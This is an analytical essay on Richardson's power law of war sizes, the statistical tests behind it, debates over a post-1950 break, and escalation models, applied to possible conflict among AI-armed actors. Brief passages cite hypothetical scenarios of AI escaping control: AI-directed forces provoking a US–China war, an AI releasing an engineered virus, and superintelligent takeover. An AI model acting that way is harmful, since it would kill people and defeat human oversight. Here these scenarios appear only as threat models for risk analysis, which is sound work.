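# The power law of war sizes as a model for conflict among AI-armed actors

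## What is the power law of war sizes, and why apply it to AI?

The power law of war sizes is a statistical pattern in the death tolls of wars between states. Most such wars are small and a few are enormous. Each tenfold increase in deaths reduces the number of wars by the same factor, so one formula covers both border wars and world wars. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, described the pattern in the 1940s, and researchers now call it Richardson's law. If states, firms, armed groups or AI systems come to fight using advanced AI, their conflicts might follow the same pattern and cause disasters of every size, or they might cause only minor disasters and total ones.

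### Richardson's two claims

Richardson (1881–1953) spent most of his career on weather forecasting. He was a pacifist who had driven an ambulance in the First World War. He began compiling a list of wars in about 1940 and continued until his death, according to American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*. Two books published posthumously in 1960 brought the work a wide readership.

He made two claims about the record, which *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates in modern terms. The first is that the sizes of wars follow a power law. The second is that wars begin at random, at a steady average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. This means the chance that a war will begin this year does not depend on how many began last year or on how long the peace has lasted.

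Richardson (1944), in *The Distribution of Wars in Time*, tested the claim about timing on Quincy Wright's list of 299 outbreaks of war between 1500 and 1931. He counted the years with no outbreak, with one, with two and so on, and compared these counts with what a Poisson process with the same average, 0.69 outbreaks a year, would produce.

| Outbreaks in the year | Years observed | Years expected under a Poisson process |
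|---|---|---|
| 0 | 223 | 216.2 |
| 1 | 142 | 149.7 |
| 2 | 48 | 51.8 |
| 3 | 15 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 |

Chance alone could explain differences this small. Richardson pointed out that factory accidents and deaths by horse kick follow the same law, and he wrote of "a persistent background of probability" behind the outbreak of wars. The law did not fit over longer spans. When he cut the period into eight blocks of 54 years, the busiest had 54 outbreaks and the quietest 16, which is too uneven for a constant rate. He still found no steady drift, since the first half had 143 outbreaks and the second half 156. More recently, *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* reported that the gaps between interstate conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law of their own, which would count against the Poisson claim.

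The sizes of wars could follow a power law even if Richardson were wrong about their timing, for example if wars arrived in bursts. Together, though, his claims about size and timing describe a stationary process, meaning one whose probabilities do not change over time. New weapons and new kinds of combatant could change those probabilities.

### The formula and its exponent

In symbols, the claim about sizes is

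P(size at least x) ∝ x^(−a)

The left side is the probability that a war kills at least x people, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The tail exponent, a, sets how fast this probability falls as x grows. When a is smaller, a larger share of wars are huge.

Many papers, including Clauset's, give a different exponent, α, for the probability density, which describes how likely a war is to have a size very close to x. The formula above describes wars of size x or more. The density is proportional to x^(−α), and summing it over all sizes from x upward gives a quantity proportional to x^(−(α − 1)), so a = α − 1. Clauset estimates α at 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, which makes a equal to 0.53. Confusing the two exponents leads to large errors, because a tenfold increase in size reduces the density by a factor of about 34 but reduces the probability of a war at least that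 large by a factor of only 3.4. All exponents below are values of a.

With a = 0.53, the formula implies that of the wars that reach 10,000 deaths, 2^(−0.53), or about 69%, would reach at least 20,000, and 10^(−0.53), or just over 29%, would reach at least 100,000. The shares are the same for any starting size, so of the wars that reach a million deaths, about 69% would reach two million and just over 29% would reach ten million.

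A bell curve has no such constant ratio. The chance of landing at least two standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 44, at least four is about 1 in 32,000, and at least eight is less than 1 in a quadrillion, so each doubling of the distance reduces the chance by a much larger factor than the one before. Human heights roughly follow a bell curve, which is why nobody is twice as tall as the average adult. Clauset imagines Americans whose heights follow a power law instead, with the real average of about 1.7 metres. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring these people in random order would find long runs of tiny people and then a giant whose height alone substantially changed the average.

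Distributions of this kind have a heavy tail: very large events are rare, but far more likely than under a bell curve. When a is below 1, the largest events also account for most of the total. There are about 0.29 times as many wars with 100,000 to a million deaths as wars with 10,000 to 100,000, but each is about ten times as deadly, so the larger band accounts for about three times as many deaths. The same holds for each higher band. Hanson (2007) extended this reasoning in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* and concluded that most of the expected harm from war lies in events that kill most people on Earth. His conclusion assumes that the formula holds far beyond any war on record.

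### The war data and what they leave out

Clauset's estimate uses data from the Correlates of War project, which the political scientist J. David Singer and the historian Mel Small began. Researchers most often use the project's list of interstate wars for claims about war size. The list contains 95 wars from 1823 to 2003, with a new one beginning every 1.91 years on average. The project defines a war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months (Sarkees, *The COW Typology of War*). An interstate war has recognised states on both sides.

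War sizes vary enormously. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) puts the median interstate war at 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War killed 16,634,907 people in battle, about 2,100 times as many. The last digits of that figure mean little. Sarkees warns that one source may report two or three times as many deaths as another for the same war, and that governments have reasons to shrink or inflate the numbers. When sources give only casualties, the project's coders estimate the dead by assuming three wounded for each person killed. Errors of this size matter a great deal for any single war, but less for the overall shape of the distribution, because the largest war killed more than 16,000 times as many people as the smallest.

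The project's definition of a battle death matters more for AI. It includes soldiers who die of wounds or of disease in the war zone, but excludes all civilians and any prisoners massacred away from combat. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), by contrast, counts civilians who die in crossfire and bombing as battle-related deaths. Richardson counted civilians killed by enemy action or starved in a siege, but not those who died in distant epidemics. He saw a power law in his figures, and Clauset sees one in the soldiers-only figures. This is some reassurance that the pattern does not come from one way of counting.

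Still, a curve for soldiers' deaths is a poor guide to the share of humanity that a conflict might kill. A war in which one side released an engineered virus could kill billions of people while causing few battle deaths.

The list also leaves out conflicts below the threshold of 1,000 deaths and all civil wars. Civil wars produce fewer very large death tolls than interstate wars, and they may be the closer comparison for firms or armed groups. The interstate list ends in 2010, according to Our World in Data's *How major sources collect data on conflicts and conflict deaths*, so it omits Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

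### The argument for applying the curve to AI

The case for carrying the pattern over to AI has three steps.

1. Human conflict has produced disasters of every size, from wars that barely reach the threshold to world wars, with no gap in between.
2. If AI improves gradually and many powers hold it, the world will resemble the one that produced those wars: many armed actors, none able to defeat all the others, who quarrel, escalate and settle.
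3. AI disasters would therefore also vary continuously in size. Moderate ones would occur, and would be more common than total ones.

As of December 2026, no study appears to have estimated a size distribution for conflict among AI-armed actors (those whose power to fight depends heavily on advanced AI). The argument therefore has to draw on war statistics, theories of conflict and AI research that had other aims. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes the literature on AI and war as almost wholly about wars between great powers, and examines whether smaller conflicts matter too, for instance by making a great-power war more likely.

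The closest thing to a size curve made with AI in mind covers catastrophes in general. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 51 catastrophes since 1500 and finds that, above a death toll of 1% of the population, frequency falls roughly in proportion to severity. Catastrophes that kill 1% happen about twice a century, and those that kill 10% about once in five centuries. The tail exponent is therefore about 1, a thinner tail than war's.

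Published scenarios of AI disasters vary widely in size, but they don't show how often disasters of each size would happen. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collects scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In one, AI-directed forces drag the United States and China into a conflict in Asia, and disrupted trade alone costs an estimated $5.5 trillion. In another, an AI releases an engineered virus that kills 2 billion people by the lower estimate.

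Each step of the argument rests on premises that could be false. The first step assumes that the sizes of past wars follow a power law, which can be tested statistically. It also assumes that the power law holds for wars larger than the Second World War, up to human extinction, although there are no data on wars of those sizes.

The argument depends most on the second step, which assumes that whatever made a few past wars grow so much larger than the rest would still affect future wars, and that AI-armed actors would escalate and settle roughly as states have done. It also assumes that faster and cheaper fighting and a larger number of fighters would change how often the largest wars occur without destroying the power-law pattern.

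The third step assumes that no actor gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to defeat all the others together. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this assumption in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, their book about superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people). "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," they write. They think any clear AI disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and that once a hostile superintelligence exists, humanity has in effect already lost. If they are right, AI disasters will fall into two clusters, survivable ones caused by weaker systems and total defeat by a superintelligence, with little in between.

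This disagreement matters because it affects how much warning societies would get before an enormous AI conflict. If AI conflicts followed the war curve with a = 0.53, about seven in ten of those that reached any given size would stay below ten times that size. Societies could expect more moderate disasters than enormous ones and might learn from the moderate ones. But sizes come in random order, so the moderate disasters might not come first. There would be a three-in-ten chance that the first conflict above a given size was more than ten times that size.

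Whether a disaster develops gradually is a separate question from whether disasters come in a continuous range of sizes. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an open takeover by an uncontrollable AI, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions pile up until society can no longer recover. An accumulative catastrophe gives earlier signs of trouble but could end in the same total loss.

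### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI conflict would "follow a power law" may mean that the tail is heavy, that severity is continuous, or that the exponent stays the same. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

Suppose that 95 of every 100 AI conflicts killed fewer than a thousand people and the other five killed everyone. Extreme outcomes would be far more common than under any bell curve fitted to the ordinary cases, but no conflict would fall between minor and total. Human heights, by contrast, vary continuously between 1.5 and 2 metres but have no heavy tail.

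A power law has both properties, and it can keep them when its exponent changes. If AI lowered the exponent a from 0.53 to 0.43, disasters would still come in every size above the threshold, and a graph of their sizes would look much as before. But the share of wars that grew to at least a thousand times the threshold would roughly double, from 2.6% to 5.1%. Someone who correctly predicted that AI disasters will vary continuously could therefore still be badly wrong about how often the worst ones will happen.

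The three-step argument supports only the conclusion that severity is continuous. That conclusion holds if conflicts can stop at any size and no threshold turns every serious conflict into a total one. The exponent, and with it the odds that Clauset and Hanson derive from past wars, would carry over only if the process that generates wars stayed stationary while both the weapons and the combatants changed.

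## Do the sizes of past wars really follow a power law?

Richardson's formula gives a straight line when both axes of a graph are logarithmic, but other distributions can look roughly straight too. A roughly straight line is therefore weak evidence of a power law, though researchers took it as proof for decades. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 numbers from each of three distributions, only one of them a power law, and all three samples looked roughly straight. They set out a stricter test, now standard for war sizes. The interstate wars of the past two centuries pass it, but there are so few of them that other distributions fit about as well.

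### How the test works

Few things follow a power law over their whole range, so the test begins with a search for a threshold above which the law might hold. Researchers try each observed war size as the threshold. They fit the best power law to the wars at least that large, then measure the widest gap between the fitted curve and the actual share of those wars that reached each size. They keep the threshold that makes this gap smallest. A threshold that is too low includes small wars that follow some other pattern, and one that is too high discards usable data. This search gave Clauset a threshold of 7,061 battle deaths, which 51 of the 95 wars on the Correlates of War list reached.

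The next task is to estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed sizes most probable. For a power law the answer is short:

a = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min)

Here n is the number of wars above the threshold, xᵢ is the size of each one and x_min is the threshold. The formula divides each war's size by the threshold, takes the natural logarithm, averages the results and takes the reciprocal of that average. For the 51 wars the average is about 1.9, so a typical war is between six and seven times the threshold, and a is 0.53. The standard error is roughly a/√n, or 0.07.

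Older studies estimated the exponent by fitting a straight line to a histogram. Clauset and colleagues tested this method and maximum likelihood on 10,000 artificial numbers whose true exponent was 1.5. Two versions of the straight-line method gave 0.39 and 0.19, while maximum likelihood gave 1.50.

Even the best-fitting power law may fit badly, so researchers test the fit with simulations. They generate thousands of artificial lists as long as the real one, drawing sizes above the threshold from the fitted power law and sizes below it from the real wars. They repeat the whole fitting procedure on each list and record its widest gap. The p-value is the share of artificial lists with a wider gap than the real one. Unlike in most statistical tests, a high p-value supports the fit, and Clauset and colleagues reject the power law at 0.1 or below. The p-value for the interstate wars is 0.78, so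 more than three-quarters of the artificial lists fit a power law less closely than the real wars did, even though their sizes above the threshold were drawn from one.

That result makes a power law plausible but doesn't rule out other curves, so the last part of the test compares it with them. Researchers calculate how probable the observed sizes would be under each curve and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The most serious alternative is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of a war's size follows a bell curve. A lognormal can also produce a few enormous wars among many small ones, but on logarithmic axes it bends steadily downward, while a power law is straight.

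### A heavy tail, but not certainly a power law

Clauset and colleagues applied the full test to 24 data sets, from earthquakes to surnames. The power law was plausible for 17 of them, but only one, word frequencies in *Moby Dick*, supported it convincingly against every rival. Their war data covered 115 wars between 1816 and 1980, measured by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring nations. The power law passed the test with a p-value of 0.20 and fitted clearly better than an exponential curve, which has no heavy tail. The lognormal fitted slightly better than the power law, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Clauset and colleagues rated the support for a power law in war as "moderate".

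Later work has not overturned that verdict. González-Val (2014), in *War size distribution*, used two sources of data and several periods. He also found moderate support for a power law and could not reject a lognormal. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, reran Clauset's calculation in an appendix and came close to his numbers, with a threshold of 6,525 deaths, an exponent of 0.51 and a p-value of 0.63. When they compared the power law with alternatives, it tied with the lognormal. They also fitted a wide range of curves to all 95 wars, and the power law came eleventh. That is a harsh test, because Clauset claims a power law only for wars above the threshold. He acknowledges that the sizes of smaller wars curve more than a power law allows, and suggests that different processes may produce them.

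Estimates of the exponent vary with the data. Richardson's estimate was about 0.5 for conflicts with more than 1,000 dead, according to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019). *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) fits three databases that include civil wars, one of them from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), and cites an earlier estimate of about 0.4 by the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman.

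| Source | Conflicts covered | Tail exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| Clauset | Interstate wars, 1823–2003 | 0.53 ± 0.07 |
| Spagat and colleagues | The same wars, refitted | 0.51 |
| Clauset and colleagues | Wars of 1816–1980, relative to the population of the warring nations | 0.7 ± 0.2 |
| Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | Correlates of War, all types of war, 1816–2007 | 0.63 ± 0.03 |
| Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | PRIO conflicts, 1946–2008 | 0.54 ± 0.06 |
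| Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | UCDP conflicts, 1989–2014 | 0.64 ± 0.07 |

All these exponents are below 1, so the largest wars dominate the total on every estimate. But the share of wars that reach a thousand times the threshold falls from about 6.3% if the exponent is 0.4 to only 0.8% if it is 0.7.

The choice between a power law and a lognormal matters even more. As an illustration, take a lognormal with a median of 350 deaths and a standard deviation of 3.5 in the natural logarithm, and keep only the part above 7,061 deaths. The average logarithm that goes into the exponent is 1.94 for this curve, close to the 1.9 of the real wars. Here is how many wars out of 51 each curve leads one to expect:

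| Battle deaths, at least | Power law, a = 0.53 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| 1 million | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 16.6 million (Second World War) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 100 million | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 1 billion | 0.09 | 0.003 |

Up to a million deaths, the curves differ by little more than one war, and 51 cases are too few to tell them apart. At a billion deaths, they differ by a factor of more than 30. Two curves can match wherever there are data and still imply very different odds for the largest events, as Clauset and colleagues warn in the case of major earthquakes and meteor impacts.

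More data would help, but they accumulate slowly. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, samples of 100 or fewer typically passed the power-law test even when they came from a lognormal or exponential distribution. The fit uses only wars above the threshold, which leaves 51 of the 95. About 50 observations are enough for a usable estimate of the exponent, but locating the threshold well took about 1,000 in their trials. Interstate wars above 7,061 deaths have begun about once every three and a half years, and at that rate the thousandth is about 3,400 years away. Including civil wars would enlarge the sample, since there have been about three times as many. Clauset leaves them out because they have different causes and a different spread of sizes, so a curve fitted to the mixture would be hard to interpret.

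This uncertainty does not affect the first step of the argument about AI, which requires only that wars have come in every size, because a lognormal also leaves no gap between sizes. Under a lognormal, however, the chance that a war will grow tenfold falls as the war gets larger, instead of staying constant as it would under a power law.

When statistical tests cannot distinguish between curves, Clauset and colleagues recommend considering which one fits what is known about how the events arise. For wars, one clue is González-Val's finding that battle deaths grow more slowly in conflicts that start with more of them. If this pattern holds at the largest sizes, huge wars would be rarer than if every war grew at the same rate.

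### Has the curve changed since 1945?

A curve fitted to two centuries of wars is a poor guide to future wars if the process that produces them changed during that time. The dispute over whether it did is mostly about the "long peace", the historian John Lewis Gaddis's name for the period since the Second World War, in which the United States and the Soviet Union never fought an all-out war despite many provocations. Some scholars think war declined in this period, while others think the world has been lucky.

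Clauset tested whether chance could explain the long peace. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, as a quarter of the wars on the list did. A large war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939. The interval fell to 2.7 years between 1914 and 1939, then rose to 12.8 between 1940 and 2003, when only five large wars began in 64 years. Clauset then simulated a world in which the distribution of war sizes never changes, keeping the 95 starting dates and repeatedly drawing a size for each war at random from the historical list. About 11% of the simulated histories had a stretch as violent as 1914–1939. In 62%, some stretch at least as long as the long peace had no more than five large wars, so by this measure the long peace is not unusual.

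The 62% deserves some caution, because the calm stretch could fall anywhere in a simulated history and the list contains few early wars. Spagat and colleagues count 38 before 1914, or about 27 in a typical 64 years. On average a quarter of those, six or seven, would be large, and chance would reduce the number to five or fewer about three times in ten. So the simulations produce many long peaces because the list has few nineteenth-century wars. Clauset shows that a stationary record often contains a calm period like the recent one somewhere. That is a weaker finding than showing that the wars since 1940 in particular were no smaller than those before.

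He also calculated how long the peace would have to last before it counted as evidence of a change. If large wars kept arriving every 12.8 years, the pattern would become statistically significant about 100 years from now. If there had been no large wars after 2003, that date would come only a few decades sooner. In the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gives the wait as 100 to 140 years and says a richer model, with information on who fought, where and why, might shorten it.

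Other statisticians have looked for a break in the record. Change-point analysis fits one curve to the wars before a given date and another to those after it, then finds the date for which the two curves best explain the data. The statistician Nils Lid Hjort applied this method to the 51 wars above Clauset's threshold in a 2018 University of Oslo blog post. The best split fell in February 1965, at the start of the main phase of the Vietnam War. The exponent was 0.45 for the 37 earlier wars and 0.93 for the 14 later ones. Those exponents imply that the share of wars reaching a hundred times the threshold fell from 12.5% to 1.4%.

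If Hjort had chosen the date in advance, chance would produce a difference that large only seven times in 1,000. But he searched for the date that made the difference greatest, and such a search will find a large difference in many records where the underlying process never changed. A general check, which assumes no particular kind of change, did not reject a constant process. A version tuned to detect a single break gave a p-value of 0.06. He concluded that a decline was plausible and that its date was very uncertain.

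Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, extended the analysis from extreme wars to wars of all sizes. Their most likely change-point was 1950, the year the Korean War began. Wars since then have killed a quarter as many people as the wars before, Nygård told Science Norway. Hjort said in the university magazine Apollon that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

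Fagan and colleagues first tested whether such methods work on heavy-tailed data. They generated 600 artificial war sizes with a single change of exponent in the middle, from 1.05 to 1.55. Most of the standard techniques failed to report exactly one change, let alone locate it. Using the most reliable of the remaining techniques, they found breaks in the real record around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the World Wars, and others around the 1830s and 1994. *Pi-Change* (2026) recovered two dominant breaks and dropped several weaker ones. But its method uses prior information about where breaks are likely, in this case the dates of the World Wars, so the result adds little independent support.

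All four analyses used Correlates of War data, so their agreement on a break in the mid-twentieth century is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be. It still makes the stationary model look doubtful. Clauset himself claims only that any change since 1945 cannot have been dramatic.

### Too few wars to detect a change

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a change that really happened. When power is low, failing to find a change is only weak evidence that none occurred. This is Spagat and colleagues' main objection to the case that the curve of war sizes has stayed constant. They calculate that if wars above the median size had become 30% rarer after 1950, their own test, on a larger list of wars than Clauset's, would detect the drop less than half the time. It would probably miss a drop of 10% or 20%, even one that affected wars of every size.

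The political scientist Bear Braumoeller's argument has the same weakness. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he fitted one power law to war sizes up to the Second World War and another to those since, could not reject the hypothesis that the slopes were equal, and concluded that war is as prone to escalate as ever. If so, he warned, a war deadlier than either World War could well happen within his readers' lifetimes. But the exponent of 0.93 for Hjort's 14 wars after 1965 has a standard error of about 0.25, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4. At the lower value, about 6% of wars above the threshold would grow a thousandfold, and at the higher one fewer than 1 in 10,000 would. Those data are therefore compatible with equal slopes, but also with enormous changes in either direction.

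Spagat and colleagues also object to the Correlates of War list itself. For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, it includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states, so it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. This makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful, which hides any later decline. They prefer Project Mars, a database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 that includes belligerents whether or not a European power recognised them.

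On this list, 1.34 wars began per year up to 1950. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the next 61 years, but only 49 did. The probability of so few under an unchanged rate is less than 1 in 10,000. Among wars above the median of 4,178 killed, about 40 were expected and 28 occurred, a shortfall that would happen by chance about 3 times in 100. The evidence weakens for larger wars, and once the minimum size passes about 8,000 killed, the drop is no longer significant even at the 10% level.

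These figures show that wars became rarer, not that their sizes changed. In the Project Mars data, the middle of the size distribution was higher after 1950 than before, unless sizes are adjusted for population. Three wars killed more than 100,000 people in the nineteenth century, seven did between 1900 and 1950, and four did in the next six decades. Wars of that size were therefore less frequent after 1950 than in the era of the World Wars, but more frequent than in the nineteenth century. The best evidence for a decline thus concerns Richardson's claim about timing and provides little information about the exponent. Hjort's evidence does concern the exponent, but it comes from the list that Spagat and colleagues distrust.

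### Dividing by population

Much of the disagreement depends on what people count. The world had about 1.26 billion people in 1850 and 6.07 billion in 2000, so a war with a million battle deaths would have killed 79 of every 100,000 people in 1850 and 16 in 2000. A series of identical wars over that period would look like a steep decline if measured by deaths per capita.

Clauset argues against dividing war deaths by world population, because doing so assumes that deaths in a war rise in proportion to the number of people everywhere. If Canada's population doubled, a war in Yemen would have to kill more people to count as the same size. He sees little evidence that wars behave this way. Spagat and colleagues reply that murder counts and murder rates are both useful. India, for example, has many more murders than El Salvador but a far lower murder rate. Their case for a change in war is much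 stronger after adjusting for population. They can then reject the hypothesis that wars killing at least 2.7 per 100,000 of the world's people have kept occurring at the same rate. Today, a war of that size would cause more than 200,000 battle deaths. An earlier study by two of them found a downward shift in war sizes at 1950 only when it adjusted for population. Hjort, a researcher at the University of Oslo, also found a significant downward trend in deaths per head.

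Deaths per head measure the risk to an average person, which has fallen. Raw deaths are a better guide to whether wars still escalate as they used to, because the process of escalation doesn't scale with world population. The question about AI is mostly about escalation, so the evidence from raw deaths is more relevant, even though it is weaker.

Braumoeller instead adjusted the number of wars. According to notes by Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, the idea is to measure how often states fight relative to the number of pairs that could fight each other. More states have more opportunities for war, so the same number of wars would show greater restraint. Clauset objects to counting every pair of states, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs and 200 states form 19,900, so a constant number of wars per year would look like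 a sixteenfold decline. Braumoeller counts only pairs within practical reach of each other. This reduces the problem but requires a judgement about which states can reach each other, and weapons that work at any distance would change that judgement.

Medical care affects even the raw counts of battle deaths. Spagat and colleagues cite the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, who argues that part of the apparent decline reflects better treatment, because many soldiers who would once have died of their wounds now survive. They accept this effect, at least in rich countries, but count the lives saved as part of the decline. Fazal's view is more useful for forecasting escalation, since two equally fierce wars can differ in battle deaths only because the wounded received better care in one of them.

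### What follows for new weapons

Suppose first that Clauset is right and the process that produces wars has not changed. His data run from the age of muskets to the age of nuclear weapons, and the number of states and the world's population grew greatly in that time. If none of this changed the process enough to detect, a forecaster could reasonably start by assuming that AI will not change it much either. A few quiet decades would also be weak evidence that large wars have become less likely. Clauset estimates a 43% chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

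That is only a starting assumption. Clauset calls the stability a "profound mystery" and offers two possible explanations. Changes that made war more likely may have offset changes that made it less likely, or Europe may have become more peaceful while Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia became less so. Either way, the constant total would be a coincidence, and a new weapon could end it. The record also starts too late to show any shift around 1789, when revolutionary France began raising mass armies. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb found no change in a list that goes back to the first century, but they have not published the data.

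If there was a break around 1950, a forecaster would have to assume that circumstances can change the process that generates wars, and that AI could change it too. Spagat and colleagues credit much of the change to the Korean War, in which each side tried to conquer the other's half of the country and failed, with terrible loss of life. They argue that American and Soviet leaders learned from it to fight limited wars and manage their rivalry. Such habits might not survive new weapons, or new combatants that had no part in forming them. Change can also be for the worse. The break that Fagan and colleagues place around 1910 came just before the two deadliest wars on record.

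A forecaster who accepts the 1950 break also has to discard most of the evidence, because the earlier wars, including both World Wars, would belong to a process that no longer operates. That leaves a few dozen conventional wars, only four of which killed more than 100,000 people in battle. These wars are too few to estimate how often the largest wars occur with existing weapons, and they give no direct evidence about weapons that do not yet exist.

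## Why do a few wars grow so much larger than the rest?

The record of past wars is too short to determine the shape of the curve, so a forecast about AI-armed actors must rely partly on an explanation of what produces it. Very different processes can produce similar curves. Word frequencies in *Moby Dick*, for example, also follow a power law. The curve for past wars will apply to AI-armed actors only if the process that produces it also operates among them.

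A war can become large by starting with intense fighting, lasting a long time, or escalating. If large wars were intense from the first day, their sizes would depend mostly on the forces each side had ready. If they were just long, the main question about AI-armed actors would be how soon they make peace. If they grew through escalation, even a small clash among AI-armed actors could become enormous, and its size would depend largely on how far the fighting intensified before it ended.

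Clauset and the political scientists Barbara Walter, Lars-Erik Cederman and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch compared these explanations in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*. They concluded that large wars become large because they escalate. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in August 2026, but the figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

### How fighting changes from year to year

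Most lists of wars give one death toll per war, so they don't show how the fighting developed. The Peace Research Institute Oslo has compiled yearly estimates of battle deaths for 1946 to 2008. Clauset and colleagues used these estimates to study 299 civil wars, with a total of 1,714 years of fighting, and 22 interstate and extra-state wars, with a total of 119 years. An extra-state war is one between a state and an armed group outside its borders. A year counted if it had at least 25 battle deaths.

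They then divided each year's deaths by the previous year's to get an escalation factor, λ. A factor of 3 means deaths tripled, and a factor of 0.5 means they halved. The first year's deaths and the list of factors together determine the deaths in every later year. If 1,000 people die in the first year and the next two factors are 3 and 0.5, the yearly tolls are 1,000, 3,000 and 1,500, and the size of the war is their sum, 5,500.

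Measured on a logarithmic scale, duration explains only 45% of the variation in size among interstate wars, and only 15% when civil wars are included. By 2008 the Ethiopian government had been fighting the Oromo Liberation Front for 25 years, and the conflict had killed about 650 people. The Chinese civil war killed more than a million people in battle in the four years from 1946 to 1949. Large wars also did not typically begin with intense fighting.

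The intensity of a single war could change a great deal. Guatemala's civil war killed around 2,000 people a year for most of its three decades, but the toll jumped to 10,000 a year in the early 1980s before falling back. In Afghanistan, yearly deaths dropped from about 30,000 to about 5,000 after Soviet forces withdrew.

The civil wars that lasted more than a year yielded 1,415 escalation factors. In 44% of cases the factor was exactly 1, meaning no change. Many of these are probably artefacts, because the data often spread a multi-year total evenly across the years. In the remaining cases, deaths were about as likely to fall by a given proportion as to rise by it. Each further year of war carried about a 10% risk that deaths would roughly double and about a 1% risk that they would rise tenfold or more.

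A few wars can become enormous even when escalation and de-escalation are equally likely. Suppose a war's yearly deaths are equally likely to double or halve at each change. The average factor is (2 + 0.5)/2, or 1.25. After ten changes, the median war is no more intense than it was at the start, but the average intensity has risen more than ninefold because a few wars doubled much more often than they halved.

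The symmetry is also hard to reconcile with a common theory of how wars end, in which each side learns from fighting how strong the other is and so moves closer to a settlement. The theory implies that wars should tend to subside as they go on, but on the whole they did not. Clauset and colleagues suggest that commitment problems may matter more than the theory allows. In a commitment problem, the two sides may agree about who is stronger but cannot trust each other to keep a peace deal.

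### Why civil wars stay smaller

Large civil wars are an exception to the symmetry. Once the fighting killed more than about 500 people in a year, the next year tended to be less deadly, and this tendency grew stronger as the death toll rose. Below 500, the next year tended to be deadlier, but Clauset and colleagues attribute that to the data including only years with at least 25 deaths. If a war killed 30 people in one year, a large fall in the next would not appear in the data.

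They found no such cooling in large interstate wars. One possible reason is that a civil war draws on one country's population, while an interstate war can spread to other countries through alliances and across borders. Rebels are also usually less able to escalate than a government, which can raise taxes and conscript soldiers. Foreign support may loosen these limits. The United States armed the Afghan rebels against the Soviet-backed government, and that war killed just under a million people in battle between 1979 and 1992.

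Clauset and colleagues tested whether escalation could account for the sizes of civil wars by simulating thousands of years of fighting, without fitting any parameters. They gave each simulated war a duration and a first-year death toll drawn at random from the real ones, then multiplied the toll, year by year, by factors drawn from real wars at a similar level of intensity. The simulated sizes closely matched the real ones across the whole range.

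Next they removed escalation and multiplied the first year's deaths by the duration. This produced enough very small and very large civil wars, but too few with between 1,000 and 100,000 battle deaths. In these simulations, escalation was needed to produce enough mid-sized wars. If AI conflicts did not start small and grow by varying amounts, moderate disasters could become scarce even while the largest remained as common as before.

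Escalation also makes the size of a particular war very hard to predict. Clauset and colleagues simulated civil wars beginning in 2025 and 2060 in four populous countries. The most common outcome was around 50,000 battle deaths in China or India and around 10,000 in the United States or Nigeria. But most outcomes for each country fell between 1,000 and a million deaths, so a smaller country could easily have the larger war.

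### Three models of interstate war

Only 18 of the interstate and extra-state wars lasted long enough to yield escalation factors, for a total of 97. That is too few for the same kind of simulation, so Clauset and colleagues adapted the civil-war simulation in steps and compared the results with the 95 interstate wars on the Correlates of War list.

Model 1 leaves out escalation. It multiplies a war's duration by its first-year deaths. The list gives no yearly figures, so the model instead uses the total deaths of wars that lasted only one year. It fails to produce large wars, and its long wars have too few deaths for their length.

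Model 2 adds escalation. Each war starts with a first-year death toll drawn from civil wars and multiplied by 20, because interstate wars start larger. Its yearly factors come from all the civil-war factors, whatever the current level of fighting, so a huge war is as likely to grow as a small one. This change alone brings the simulated sizes surprisingly close to the real ones, though the model still produces somewhat too few of the very largest wars.

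Model 3 makes escalation stronger. It matches the sizes of real interstate wars and mostly matches how size increases with duration. The preprint describes this model in two ways. In the main text, each step uses two separately drawn factors, so a doubling and a halving can cancel out, while in the appendix each step uses one factor squared, so a doubling always becomes a fourfold rise. Clauset and colleagues take the better match as a sign that escalation may be faster in wars between states.

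The evidence for that last point is weak, because two other variants fit about as well as Model 3. One draws three factors at each step, and the other draws a single factor from a smooth curve that leaves out the artificial years of no change. If Model 2 fits worse partly because so many of its factors equal 1, the data give little reason to think that states escalate faster than rebels.

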